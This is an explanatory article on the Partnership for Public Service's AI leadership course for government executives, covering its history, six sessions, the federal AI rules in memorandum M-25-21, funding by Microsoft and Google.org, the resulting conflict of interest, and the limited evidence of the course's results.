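# The Partnership for Public Service's AI Federal Leadership Program

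## Origins, growth and participants

The AI Federal Leadership Program is a free course that teaches senior managers in the United States government how to lead the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in their agencies. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., launched it in 2019. In 2025 the Partnership renamed it the AI Government Leadership Program and opened it to managers in state and local government. Participants take the course in groups that stay together under one executive coach. Applicants don't need technical knowledge of AI.

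Samuel J. Heyman, a businessman who had started his career at the Justice Department under Robert F. Kennedy, founded the Partnership in 2001 to improve how the government attracts and keeps talented people. He hired Max Stier, a lawyer who still runs the organization, and gave it $45 million over its first decade. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trump Posed an Existential Threat. This Nonpartisan Group Pushed Back* (2026), the Partnership had grown by 2024 into a $36.5 million operation with about 175 employees. It helps agencies recruit and train people, supports the handover between presidents and gives yearly awards to civil servants. Contracts with federal agencies typically brought in about 45 percent of its revenue, partly for leadership training, which it already offered when it began to teach AI.

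### Why the course is for executives

The first cohorts came from the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top managers in the federal civil service, who rank just below political appointees. The Partnership has at times also admitted employees one level below the SES, at GS-15, the highest grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. People at these levels control budgets, contracts and staff, and many of them have never written software. One participant, a NASA official named Pollock, oversaw information technology contracts worth roughly $700 million a year at the agency's ten field centers, according to the Partnership. Someone in that job influences which AI tools an agency buys.

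Partnership staff made the case for the course in *AI Federal Leadership Program helps federal executives lead change*, arguing that good use of AI takes informed leaders as well as technical experts. *How our AI Federal Leadership Program drives progress of AI use* added that agencies had few or no processes for adopting AI, and that AI's success depended on data sharing, budgeting and staffing. Engineers can advise on these matters but usually lack the authority to decide them.

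The Partnership has an obvious interest in that argument, but outside evidence supports part of it. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed roughly 20 agency plans for complying with White House rules on AI. Many agencies named a lack of AI knowledge among their obstacles and promised training. Interior Department officials complained that the many meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion". Agencies also had to decide which of their systems were "high-impact" (roughly, those that could seriously affect people's rights or safety), and most had set up a procedure for waiving some of the required safeguards. At the departments of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development, the chief information officer was also the chief AI officer. This evidence does not show whether a six-session course is the right remedy for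 the lack of knowledge that agencies reported.

### From research papers to a first cohort

The Partnership for Public Service studied AI in government before it taught the subject. Its first publication on the subject was *The Future Has Begun*, written with the IBM Center for The Business of Government and released in January 2018. The two organizations interviewed 14 people and wrote four case studies, all of unfinished projects.

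At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employees spent about 25,000 hours a year reading and coding some 300,000 accounts of workplace injuries. The bureau let software assign 5 percent of the codes in 2014 and nearly half by 2016, and found it more accurate on average than a trained person. In Johnson County, Kansas, a system identified 200 residents as likely to go to jail, so that the county could offer them services first. When officials checked the predictions against records for 2015, they found that 102 of the 200 had been in jail. The other cases dealt with unpredictable patrol routes for police and wildlife rangers, and with an Air Force system for answering questions about purchasing rules. The paper discloses that both of the Air Force's contractors used IBM's Watson software.

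Management was a large part of why these projects worked. The labor bureau's commissioner and other senior officials took responsibility for explaining the software to employees who feared for their jobs. The closing advice was also for leaders, who were urged to ask whether a task suits AI, allow for the upfront cost, start small, and put the data in order.

A year later the same two organizations estimated, in the Partnership for Public Service's *More Than Meets AI* (February 2019), that more than 130,000 federal employees worked in occupations that AI could change in the near term. The Treasury Department had the largest share, at 36 percent of its staff. They took a 2013 ranking of 702 occupations by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, kept those with a 90 percent or higher probability of computerization, matched them to federal job codes and counted the people in those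 jobs. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one ranking, made well before today's language models, and the Partnership conceded that it could not predict what share of the occupations AI would affect.

The February paper is closer to the later course in its discussion of training. Only 53.3 percent of federal employees were satisfied with the training for their current job, 12.7 percentage points below the private sector. The paper called on Congress and the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, to fund AI training. It also called for a federal job category for AI specialists and a central team that could bring in outside talent temporarily.

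The Partnership for Public Service's *More Than Meets AI Part II* (2019) followed in July and took up risk. Its authors drew on four roundtables and a round of interviews, 68 participants in all, and named five main challenges:

- Bias, as when a Toronto startup trained a tool to detect Alzheimer's disease on native English speakers from Ontario, and the tool then took other people's accents for symptoms.
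- Security, because attackers could corrupt the data from which a system learns or extract personal information from it.
- Transparency, where the warning example was a Houston school district that had used a private company's secret formula to judge teachers. It gave up the tool after the teachers' union sued.
- Employee knowledge, since agencies often fell short on AI training.
- Budget and procurement rules, which make most agencies plan their spending two years ahead, too early to know what technology they will want.

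In its own later summary of the paper the Partnership left out bias, though the authors had put it first.

As a remedy, the paper pointed to Canada, where a government directive sorted automated decision systems into four levels by their possible impact. High-impact programs needed outside review and repeated staff training, and a person had to make the final decision. Canada had also begun a pilot course in digital skills for public servants in January 2019. But the paper argued against American agencies waiting until every risk was under control. It quoted Joshua Marcuse, a Defense Department adviser, who thought that moving too slowly was usually more dangerous than letting some projects fail.

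The first cohort of federal executives started in the same year. In *Supporting the use of artificial intelligence*, the Partnership called it the AI Federal Leadership Cohort and said it launched a year after the Partnership set up its AI research portfolio, which suggests that the course grew out of the research. The February paper had recommended that the government pay for AI training, but the course relied instead on support from Microsoft, Google and the Ford Foundation.

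### Growth and the opening to states

The program first expanded in 2021, according to the timeline on the Partnership's page *The AI Center for Government*. It grew to two cohorts and added a virtual option for executives outside Washington. In March of that year, the Partnership piloted a regional cohort for federal leaders on the West Coast, and then ran one for the Southeast with in-person sessions in Atlanta. The Atlanta sessions may have taken place somewhat later than the timeline implies, since the Partnership for Public Service's *AI Federal Leadership Program Fall 2021 Application* (2021) said teaching would be virtual through the end of the year because of the pandemic.

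By fall 2024 the program was much larger. The Partnership reported in *Expanding leadership training in AI* that 140 senior executives from almost 30 agencies had enrolled in that fall's run of the course. Together they oversaw $215 billion of the federal budget and more than 27,000 employees. The growth did not come from admitting lower ranks, because that run was open only to members of the Senior Executive Service and their equivalents, according to a flyer from the Partnership for Public Service (2024). GS-15 employees are eligible again today.

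In October 2024 the Partnership announced that it would open a Center for Federal AI with a grant from Google's charitable arm. It launched the center in March 2025 as the AI Center for Government, with the course as its main program. The Partnership dropped "federal" from the names of both the center and the course that year because it had decided to teach state and local officials too.

It wrote in *AI Government Leadership Program helps public servant define data terminology* that it did so because the Trump administration was trying to shift federal services to localities and because leaders at every level of government faced overlapping problems with AI. The Partnership for Public Service's *2024-2025 Impact Report* gives much the same explanation and adds that cuts to the federal government were putting "intense pressure" on states and cities to meet public needs.

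In February 2025 the Partnership laid off more than 40 people, over a quarter of its staff, including some in its leadership institute. Nextgov's *Partnership for Public Service lays off dozens of staff* (2025) traced the cuts at least partly to a forecast of few or no new government contracts. The administration later canceled most of the Partnership's existing training contracts. In the impact report, Stier and the board's chairman acknowledged that the administration had reduced their ability to work at the federal level. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Stier had earlier resisted expanding to state and local government because of the scale of the task, but now saw a need and an opportunity. The official reasons are plausible, and the loss of federal business gave the Partnership another reason to look for students outside the federal government.

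Federal executives can still apply. The cycle that began in September 2026 has separate cohorts for federal leaders and for state and local leaders.

### Who has taken part

The Partnership has published totals of participating agencies but no full list. The federal participants it has named publicly come from NASA, the State Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS participant, Chazara Clark-Smith, leads AI strategy and governance in the agency's Chief Technology Office, according to *Partnership program helps leaders at all levels of government advance AI expertise*. Homeland Security employees have at least applied, since the Partnership's *AI Government Leadership Program Application* for early 2026 carried a notice that the department's firewall might block their forms. Among state participants, the Partnership has profiled Stephanie Garland, data literacy director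 at Maryland's Department of Information Technology.

It is hard to establish how many people have taken the course because the published figures measure different things. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public-sector business, gave one in *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* (2024). The others come from the Partnership's own publications, including its year-end review, *2025 in review* (2026), and a short entry in its online history, *First AI training program launched*.

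| Date or period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, before the 2025 renaming | 228, from 37 agencies and 21 states | Graduates | Partnership for Public Service |
| October 2024 | 550, from more than 50 agencies and 35 states | Senior career leaders trained since 2019 | Dahut |
| May 2025 | More than 600 | Leaders trained over 11 cycles | Partnership for Public Service |
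| Mid-2025 | More than 850 | Executives trained since 2019 | Partnership for Public Service |
| 2025 | More than 300, from over 30 states | State and local civil servants trained | Partnership for Public Service |
| 2019 to 2025 | Over 1,200 | Federal leaders enrolled | Partnership for Public Service |
| 2025 | Some 400, from 44 states | State and local leaders enrolled | Partnership for Public Service |

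Different definitions may explain some of the spread in these figures. Graduation requires full attendance, so there should be fewer graduates than enrollees. The figure of 228 graduates also dates from an earlier stage of the program. For state and local leaders, 300 may be the number trained and 400 the number who signed up, though the Partnership has not confirmed this.

The Partnership published two totals for people trained since 2019, 600 and 850, within a short time of each other. The first state and local group, with just over 60 members, would account for only about a quarter of the difference. The larger total may include a cycle that was still running, but that is a guess.

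The total of 1,200 federal leaders is the hardest to reconcile with the other figures. If 550 had taken part by October 2024, about 650 more must have enrolled by the end of 2025, more than in the previous five years combined. With the 400 state and local leaders, that makes about 1,050 new participants. They would fill 35 to 42 cohorts at the present size of 25 to 30 people, but the Partnership's timeline for 2025 lists eight. Some of the 1,200 may have enrolled before 2025 and dropped out, and cohorts may have been larger than they are now, but there would have to be a great many dropouts or much larger cohorts to close the gap.

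The Partnership for Public Service reported in its latest annual report, the *2025-2026 Impact Report*, that it had trained more than 1,500 federal leaders and 600 state and local ones. Those figures cover all the courses of its leadership institute, and the report gives no separate total for the AI program.

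## What the course teaches and how it runs

Most participants have taken much the same course. The Partnership for Public Service gave three goals when it advertised the fall 2021 cycle, and it has kept them almost word for word. The course aims to educate decision-makers about the opportunities AI offers, show them good practice in making the case for AI solutions and developing them, and prepare them to build AI into their strategies and equip their staff. The 2026 flyers, such as the Partnership for Public Service's *AI Government Leadership Program Fall 2026*, add that staff should learn to use AI "responsibly". Otherwise the goals are mostly about adopting AI, and the course covers risk mainly in the later sessions.

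The course focuses on the work a manager does around an AI project, such as justifying it, fitting it into the agency's plans and preparing the people who will use it. The Partnership states that the course "is not a technical training".

### From application to graduation

Applications for the fall 2026 cycle opened on June 1 and closed on July 10. Candidates describe their professional experience and objectives. The Partnership for Public Service calls admission competitive and looks for people who will "actively engage with the program". Its course page doesn't list the full criteria or an acceptance rate. Some agencies have their own rules about who may apply. An agency can arrange with the Partnership to select its own candidates, though the Partnership still confirms each place.

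Some applicants need a supervisor's endorsement. The Partnership for Public Service's *Supervisor Approval Form to Attend AI Federal Leadership Program* (2024) contained only a description of the course, spaces for names and contact details, and a signature line. Supervisors approved the employee's attendance but did not have to name a problem for the employee to work on, or promise staff or money for any plan that came out of the course.

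The Partnership then assigns each participant to a cohort and its coach. Many coaches are former federal leaders, with experience in executive coaching, organizational development and training. The Partnership does not list knowledge of AI among their shared qualifications. This knowledge seems to come mostly from guest speakers, who appear at most sessions, and from specialists who join the coaches for online office hours between some sessions. Participants can ask more technical questions during the office hours.

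The course begins with a one-hour online orientation, followed by six three-hour sessions. Federal cohorts meet in the morning and state and local cohorts meet in the afternoon, Eastern time. Participants get a small amount of pre-work before each session, such as an article or a video.

The sessions total 18 hours, or 19 with the orientation, which is about two and a half working days. The total has not changed since at least 2024, but the Partnership now fits it into a shorter period.

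| Cycle | First session | Last session | Weeks from first to last | Hours in session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | October 31, 2024 | March 13, 2025 | 19 | 18 |
| Spring 2026 | April 23, 2026 | July 16, 2026 | 12 | 18 |
| Fall 2026 | September 10, 2026 | December 10, 2026 | 13 | 18 |

The change came after fall 2025, when the Partnership for Public Service was still advertising six sessions over six months. Its documents for spring 2026 give different lengths. *AI Government Leadership Program Spring 2026* has "3 months" in its heading and four months in its text, and a December 2025 version of the course page still listed six. The session dates are a better guide. They span 13 weeks instead of 19, with sessions two or three weeks apart instead of about four. The shorter schedule may be easier for a busy executive to keep clear, but it leaves less time between sessions to try out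 ideas on colleagues.

For the use case project, participants take a real problem at their own agency and draw up a "roadmap for leading change via an AI solution". They don't have to build anything during the course. According to the Partnership for Public Service, past subjects include help with medical prognosis and writing regulations, finding trends in data, chatbots for new employees, digitizing documents and identifying fraudulent products.

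A later list from the Partnership for Public Service gives more space to projects that prepare the agency itself. Participants trained staff, set up working groups within and between agencies, or reviewed how their agencies oversee and buy AI. Others worked on chatbots for customer service or on finding fraudulent drug claims across the internet. A participant can apparently complete the project without proposing new software. Neither list shows how common each type of project is.

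People must attend and participate to graduate. The Partnership makes exceptions for family and work emergencies and gives materials to people who miss part of a session. It doesn't mention an exam or list an approved project plan as a requirement, so graduating shows that someone attended and took part, but not how much they learned.

### The six sessions

The Partnership publishes the titles and dates of the sessions but no syllabus. In an older article about the course, it described five areas of study, most of which resemble a session title closely enough to suggest what that session covers. The titles have hardly changed since 2024, so the description is probably still broadly accurate.

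The fall 2026 cycle began on September 10 with a session called "AI leadership fundamentals", which was titled "AI Fundamentals" in 2024. It covers AI's capabilities and limitations, which executives need to understand before they decide where their agencies should use it. The Partnership has not said publicly how far the session goes into how language models work or why they make mistakes.

In "Designing an AI strategy", on September 24, participants plan how to carry out AI strategies in line with their agency's mission. "Fostering an AI-ready culture", on October 15, is the best documented of the six. Participants review their organization's culture, discuss how to make people more comfortable with AI, and plan coalitions to support AI projects. The description treats discomfort with AI as something for leaders to reduce, and does not mention how they might distinguish an employee who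 dislikes change from one who has noticed a fault in the system.

Very little is public about "Establishing AI governance", held on November 5. AI governance means the roles, rules and checks an agency uses to choose and oversee its AI systems. None of the five areas of study covers it by name, so the best clues to the content are past projects on working groups, oversight and procurement. "Responsibly leading AI", on November 19, almost certainly covers the ethical part of the course, where participants discuss bias, fairness and transparency.

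The last session, "The future of AI in government", is scheduled for December 10. In its fall 2024 flyer, *AI Federal Leadership Program*, the Partnership for Public Service said that the first five sessions covered the core objectives and the last one summarized them. Public materials don't show which future developments the session now covers, or whether it is still mainly a review. Learning from peers in other agencies, the remaining area of study, has no session of its own and presumably runs through all six.

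### Governance under the White House memorandum

Federal executives who reach the governance session already have detailed instructions to follow. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, tells agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI and sets out what they must do to control its risks. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the memorandum to agency heads on April 3, 2025. It replaced one from the Biden administration.

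The public descriptions of the course do not mention M-25-21, so any comparison of the two must rely on session titles, areas of study and past projects. The table lists the main duties in M-25-21 with the closest match in the course. "Large agencies" are the 24 covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, including all the cabinet departments.

| Duty under M-25-21 | Deadline, counted from April 3, 2025 | Nearest match in public course material |
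|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | 60 days | None |
| Convene an AI governance board (large agencies) | 90 days | Title of the governance session; projects that set up working groups |
| Publish an AI strategy (large agencies) | 180 days | Strategy session |
| Publish a compliance plan | 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | None |
| Write a policy on generative AI | 270 days | None |
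| Apply minimum practices to high-impact AI | 365 days | Oversight plans; discussion of bias, fairness and transparency |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses (most agencies) | Every year | None |

The chief AI officer at a large agency must hold a post at the Senior Executive Service level or equivalent, so the course draws participants from the same ranks as these officers. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs the governance board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include people responsible for cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights, among other fields.

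The most demanding duties concern high-impact AI. Under Vought's definition, a system is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system under realistic conditions before using it. If the vendor will not share the underlying model, the agency can query the system and study its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harm to the public. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system checks the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

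Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by its decisions should, when appropriate, get a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. Users and the public need a way to give feedback. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The officer may do so only if compliance would raise the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

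The deadline for these practices was in early April 2026, about two weeks before orientation for the spring participants. The federal executives in both 2026 cycles have therefore taken the course while working under the full set of rules.

The course's project list shows why participants need to know the rules. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for diagnosing patients or assessing their risks, so a tool for medical prognosis could need all of the minimum practices. A chatbot that tells new employees where to find a form probably would not. The governance session would be a natural place for participants to learn this difference.

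Much of the remaining work depends on the agency. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, described its procedure in *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, published in September 2025 and written by Perryn Ashmore, then its acting chief AI officer. A board under the agency's director meets at least quarterly. It reviews impact assessments, rules on waiver requests and decides whether a project may move to the next stage of development. It can also suspend a system's permission to operate.

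The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing. According to Whitman's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025), an oversight committee at the agency reviews every request to use AI, and a more senior board approves the high-impact ones. Approved systems must be registered again each year.

A three-hour session for people from many agencies could hardly teach all these procedures, but it could cover the duties they have in common, above all how to recognize a high-impact system and what to ask before signing for its risks. Vought wants trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to have the power to accept risk, so the person who signs may well be an ordinary program executive. A title isn't enough to tell whether the course prepares people for that.

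State and local participants need to know the law of their own state or city, because M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies. Separate cohorts would let coaches adapt the material, but the Partnership publishes the same session titles for both groups.

### Risk and human decisions

The Partnership has written only a few sentences about how it teaches risk, though that is more than it has written about its governance session. Before the 2025 renaming, it wrote that ethics are "at the forefront of the conversation". Participants discuss bias, fairness and transparency, and learn to design oversight plans that check the quality and accuracy of what their AI models produce. The Partnership also stresses to them that AI "should not be making any decisions", but should detect things, sort information or find trends, and that people should then evaluate the results.

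This is a sensible rule for the kind of software on the project list. If a model flags a product as a possible fake, an investigator can look at it. The rule also makes clear that a named person is responsible for the outcome.

The Partnership's rule is less helpful when the human decision is mostly a formality. An official with hundreds of cases and a computer-ranked list may simply work down the list, so that the software largely determines the decisions even though the official makes every one. M-25-21 deals with this better because its test is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, and Vought specified that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An executive who remembered only the Partnership's rule might wrongly conclude that having a person at the end of the process makes a system low-risk.

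The Partnership's rule is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can act on other software, for example by sending messages or changing files, without asking a person each time. Taken literally, the rule would exclude agents altogether, since an agent has to decide what to do next. A looser reading is that people should make the decisions that affect the public while the agent chooses the steps in between. Someone would then have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval, and who can stop it. The published account of the course doesn't include a method for doing this.

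M-25-21 allows more automation. Its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems, and Vought gave the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately, without waiting for a person, to prevent harm. The agency must still decide who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it. The memorandum has no separate rules for AI agents, so executives have to apply the general ones themselves.

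Federal agencies were already planning for agents in 2025. Whitman listed "agentic workflows" among GSA's current or planned uses of AI, in which software gathers the relevant regulations, checks the inputs and produces recommendations for contracting officers and program managers. This fits the Partnership's rule because the process ends in a recommendation. But an officer who sees only the recommendation could miss a regulation that the software left out two steps earlier.

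Other organizations have begun to teach the subject. In July 2026 GSA started a free, advanced online course, "Mastering Agentic AI Systems", with nine weekly one-hour classes for federal and state employees and members of the military. InnovateUS's *Working with AI Agents in the Public Sector*, a one-hour session on November 16, 2026, was for people with less technical knowledge. It covered how agents differ from chatbots and how to tell useful innovation from marketing.

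The Partnership's session titles, flyers and application pages for 2026 do not mention AI agents. Nor does the description of the *Public Service AI Summit 2026*, a separate conference that the Partnership's AI Center for Government held on November 17, although its themes included responsible AI and governance. Agents may well come up in the session on the future of AI, or when a guest speaker or participant raises them.

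The public outline also leaves out several older and better-known risks: privacy, attacks on AI systems, employees who paste sensitive information into public chatbots, and dependence on a single supplier. It does not mention systems that behave in ways their operators did not intend, either. M-25-21 addresses most of these at least briefly. For instance, Vought advised agencies to write contracts that prevent "vendor lock-in" and listed deliberate manipulation of AI by outsiders as a source of risk.

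The two-page flyer omits risks that the Partnership clearly knows about, so it is weak evidence of what coaches and speakers discuss in class. The Partnership named security as one of the main challenges of AI in a 2019 paper, and in 2024 it cohosted a summit for senior executives with sessions on using AI safely and on strategies for reducing its risks.

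## Who pays for the program

Participants and their employers pay nothing for the course. Microsoft and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, sponsor the current cycle, according to a flyer from the Partnership for Public Service (2026). The sessions are online, so agencies have no travel costs, but each executive spends about 19 working hours on the course.

The public record is clear about who the sponsors are and patchy about how much they give.

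| Sponsor | When the Partnership has named it | Published amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | 2019 launch, 2021 | $600,000 | The program |
| Google or Google.org | 2019 launch, 2021, 2025, 2026 | $10 million | The whole AI Center for Government |
| Microsoft | 2019 launch, 2021, 2025, 2026 | None for the program | Not applicable |

### What each sponsor gave

The Ford Foundation approved its $600,000 grant in September 2020 for the period from August 2020 to July 2022, an average of $300,000 a year. The grant was core support for a program to train public sector leaders on the "risks, challenges, and opportunities" of using AI and machine learning in government services. The program grew from one cohort to two during the grant period.

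These dates don't quite fit the Partnership for Public Service's online history, which names Ford as a partner in the 2019 launch, about a year before the grant began. Ford may have made an earlier grant, or the Partnership may have grouped all its early sponsors together. When the AI Center for Government opened in March 2025, Jennifer Ives, the Partnership's vice president for AI, thanked only Google.org and Microsoft as "founding supporters" in *Launching the AI Center for Government* (2025). The Partnership's *2024 Impact Report* does list Ford among those giving $1 million or more to the organization as a whole.

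Google.org's grant is much bigger, at $10 million. Dahut announced it on October 16, 2024, at Google's public-sector conference in Washington. The money came from a $75 million fund for teaching Americans AI skills. The Partnership's entire leadership institute, which trains thousands of officials a year, spent $8.3 million in 2024, according to the Partnership's accounts.

The money was for the new center, and the course is only one part of that. In its announcement, the Partnership for Public Service (2024) gave the center four aims, all of them then limited to the federal government:

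- Develop leaders by teaching them "how to evaluate AI claims and assess AI use cases".
- Help agencies attract, train and keep AI professionals and people early in their careers.
- Raise AI literacy through continuing education that brings together different fields and sectors.
- Recognize and promote effective uses of AI by celebrating the agencies behind them.

The course falls under the first aim. The Partnership for Public Service's list of the center's programs also includes an internship program and a course for early-career and technology staff who are new to government. Neither Google nor the Partnership has published the course's share of the $10 million or the number of years the grant covers, so dividing the grant by the number of participants would not give a meaningful cost per person.

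The Partnership's donor list places Google.org in the $250,000 to $499,999 band, far below its $10 million grant, so the Partnership can't have counted most of the grant as a gift for the year the list covers. The Partnership's balance sheet for the end of 2024 includes a "refundable advance" of $9.1 million, which is money received before the recipient has met the conditions attached to it. Much of that may be Google.org's grant, but the balance sheet does not name the source.

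Even less is known about Microsoft's contribution, since neither the company nor the Partnership has published an amount for the course. In January 2026 the Partnership described the support from Google.org and Microsoft only as "generous" and "multiyear". The closest available figure comes from the same donor list, which puts Microsoft between $500,000 and $999,999. That range covers gifts to the whole Partnership and may leave out money Microsoft had promised for later years.

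### What the sponsors sell to agencies

Microsoft and Google both sell AI to the agencies whose executives take the course. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (September 2025) announced an agreement with GSA on prices for federal agencies. Agencies that already had G5, a Microsoft license with extra security features, could get the AI assistant Copilot free for up to 12 months. Microsoft also offered AI agents with no per-agent fee, discounts on cloud computing, and $20 million in support services to help agencies use the products.

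Agencies had until September 2026 to sign up. After the free year they would pay for Copilot, though GSA promised "substantial discounts", some of which could last up to 36 months. An agency that joined at the deadline would have to decide around September 2027 whether Copilot was worth paying for. By then its employees would have had a year to build their routines around it. Executives now taking the course may well have a say in that decision.

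Google's offer came a month earlier and was even cheaper. GSA (2025) announced that an entire agency could have "Gemini for Government" for 47 cents, including research tools and software for employees to build their own AI agents. FedScoop reported that the price was for one year. *Transforming Federal AI Adoption* (Khalsa, 2026), a post for the reseller Carahsoft, gave September 30, 2026 as the last day to buy at that price and get free setup help. GSA had described the offer as valid "through 2026", which may have meant the federal fiscal year that ended on that day.

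Dahut's job connects the grant with the sales. As head of Google's public-sector business, she announced Google.org's gift to the Partnership, and ten months later she praised the Gemini agreement in GSA's press release.

### The conflict of interest

The sponsors gain when agencies adopt AI, even when an agency would be better off without it. A good course should sometimes lead an executive to reject a product or let a free trial lapse, and either decision could cost a sponsor money. This could affect the teaching even if the companies never interfere, because a nonprofit that hopes to renew a large grant has a reason to avoid topics that would annoy the donor.

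The course's stated goals give this worry some support. Ford paid for training on both risks and opportunities, but the goals the Partnership for Public Service advertised for fall 2021, midway through Ford's grant, left out the risks. Participants did discuss some of the risks in class. The center's fourth aim is similarly one-sided. It includes recognition for agencies that use AI well, but none of the published aims includes recognition for agencies that test a system, find it inadequate and drop it.

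The sponsors also spoke at the center's opening. Route Fifty's *Partnership for Public Service launches AI Center for Government* (2025) reported that Dahut told the audience AI could give officials "a superpower". Angela Heise, who runs Microsoft's public-sector business, spoke about making government services easier to use and trust. New York City's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, warned that leaders might be tempted to abandon AI projects after bad headlines, and urged them to be bold. Sponsors often speak at launches, and their remarks there may not reflect what the program teaches, but the speakers in Route Fifty's account mostly urged agencies to move faster.

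Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, was on the Partnership's board in June 2024, four months before the grant, according to the Partnership's *2023 Impact Report*. A year later he was still one of its 16 members. There is no public sign that he had any part in the grant or the course. Microsoft had no executive on the board in either year.

There are also good arguments for this arrangement. The Partnership, which sells no AI products, chooses the participants and assigns the coaches. Its two corporate sponsors are rivals, so neither could easily use the course to advertise its own software, although both benefit if agencies buy more AI. Executives who learn to evaluate AI claims should also be harder for vendors to mislead.

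Google.org's other October 2024 grant was $5 million to InnovateUS, which trains state and local government employees. Dahut wrote that the InnovateUS curriculum would include access to Google's own Career Certificates, but mentioned no Google product when describing the Partnership's grant.

Free tuition also helps agencies that have little money for training. If the Partnership charged for the course, it would depend on agencies' money instead, which is also risky. It earned $14.9 million in service fees in 2024, before the Trump administration canceled most of its training contracts. A course that relied on those fees might have shrunk just as agencies were writing their AI plans.

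Published criticism of the sponsorship is hard to find. Route Fifty named both companies as backers and quoted their executives but did not question their sponsorship. The scarcity of criticism is only weakly reassuring, because few people outside the Partnership have written about the course.

The Partnership for Public Service's donation page, *Ways to Give*, links to a Gift Acceptance Policy, but the page itself does not specify whether donors may suggest speakers or comment on course material. It also advertises a top rating from Charity Navigator, a charity evaluator, for financial health, accountability and transparency. That rating does not establish whether donors influence what a charity teaches, so a clear rule about donors would be more reassuring.

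This evidence shows a conflict of interest, but no sign that Microsoft or Google has used it to shape the course. This would be much easier to judge if the Partnership published its syllabus, its guest speakers and their employers, and its rules on sponsors. The most revealing part of the syllabus would be what, if anything, it teaches about dependence on a single supplier, because a supplier offering a cheap first year has good reason to encourage the dependence that agencies have good reason to avoid.

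### How federal employees may accept free training

State and local participants must follow their own governments' ethics rules. Federal employees generally may not accept gifts from companies that do business with their agency, and a free place on a course could count as one. Under an exception in section 4111 of title 5 of the United States Code, they may accept contributions toward training outside government from organizations that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the category for charities. The Partnership has that status, but Microsoft does not. Section 209 of the criminal code, which bars outsiders from adding to a federal employee's salary, does not apply to these contributions.

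The government's ethics rules also exempt from their gift ban free attendance and course materials that an employee accepts under section 4111, according to the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. The agency must first approve them under the Office of Personnel Management's training rules.

Those training rules, also in the eCFR, require an employee to get written permission from the agency head or the head's delegate to accept a free place. That official must first decide that the place is not a reward for the employee's earlier work for the organization, and that accepting it would not cast doubt on the employee's ability to work fairly and objectively or compromise the integrity of government programs and decisions. Acceptance must also be compatible with the Ethics in Government Act and otherwise proper in the circumstances.

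When several organizations fund a single contribution, the rules apply to the one that selects the recipients and administers the money. For this course, that appears to be the Partnership, so Microsoft and Google.org can pay without the agency having to treat either as the giver.

Under a separate rule about conferences, whether officials can attend for free depends partly on who chooses them. In one official example, an Air Force contractor pays an industry association $4,000 so that five officials can attend a seminar free. If the contractor picks the five, they aren't allowed to go, partly because it chose them and partly because each place is worth more than $480. If the association picks them, an official can attend with written permission, as long as attending serves the agency's interest. The contractor pays either way, but when the association chooses, the contractor can't give the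 seats to the people who handle its contracts.

The conference rule also lists things for an agency to consider, such as any pending matter that affects whoever sent the invitation and whether people with different views also have access to the government. The training rules have no such list, but they tell officials to evaluate the circumstances of each case fully. That allows an agency to ask whether an executive is about to choose between Microsoft's and Google's products, and it would be wise to do so. A supervisor's signature on the Partnership's 2024 approval form would not, by itself, show that anyone had asked.

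The agency must keep a record of the employee's name, the organization's name, the amount and purpose of the contribution, and a copy of the permission. Since the Partnership counts as the organization, an agency could apparently comply without mentioning Microsoft or Google in the record.

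## What is known about results

The Partnership has published survey figures on participants' satisfaction and learning, accounts from a few graduates of what they did afterwards, and one detailed example of results at an agency. No independent evaluation of the program appears to be public.

### Satisfaction and learning

In May 2025 the Partnership for Public Service reported that an average of 90 percent of graduates believed the program had made them better leaders. This is best read as a measure of satisfaction, because it records graduates' opinions of the course and of themselves, which their staff and supervisors might not share.

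Before the program was renamed in 2025, the Partnership for Public Service said that more than 90 percent of graduates over six cycles agreed that they better understood what adopting and managing AI in the federal government involves.

The Partnership did not give the full survey questions or say how many people answered them. If only half the graduates replied, 90 percent of respondents would be 45 percent of all graduates. Both figures also exclude people who dropped out, who may have been the least satisfied.

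Participants' agreement that they understand AI better is also weak evidence of how much they learned, since an executive who arrived knowing almost nothing could truthfully agree after one good lecture. A short test before the first session and again after the last would be more informative. Participants could, for example, identify which of ten systems count as high-impact under M-25-21. The Partnership has published no results of this kind.

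The Partnership has not published a comparison between participants and similar executives who didn't take the course, many of whom were presumably also learning about AI in these years. Admission is competitive, so it could make a comparison fairly cheaply by asking participants and rejected applicants a year later what they had done about AI. The two groups would differ somewhat, but everyone in them would have wanted to take the course.

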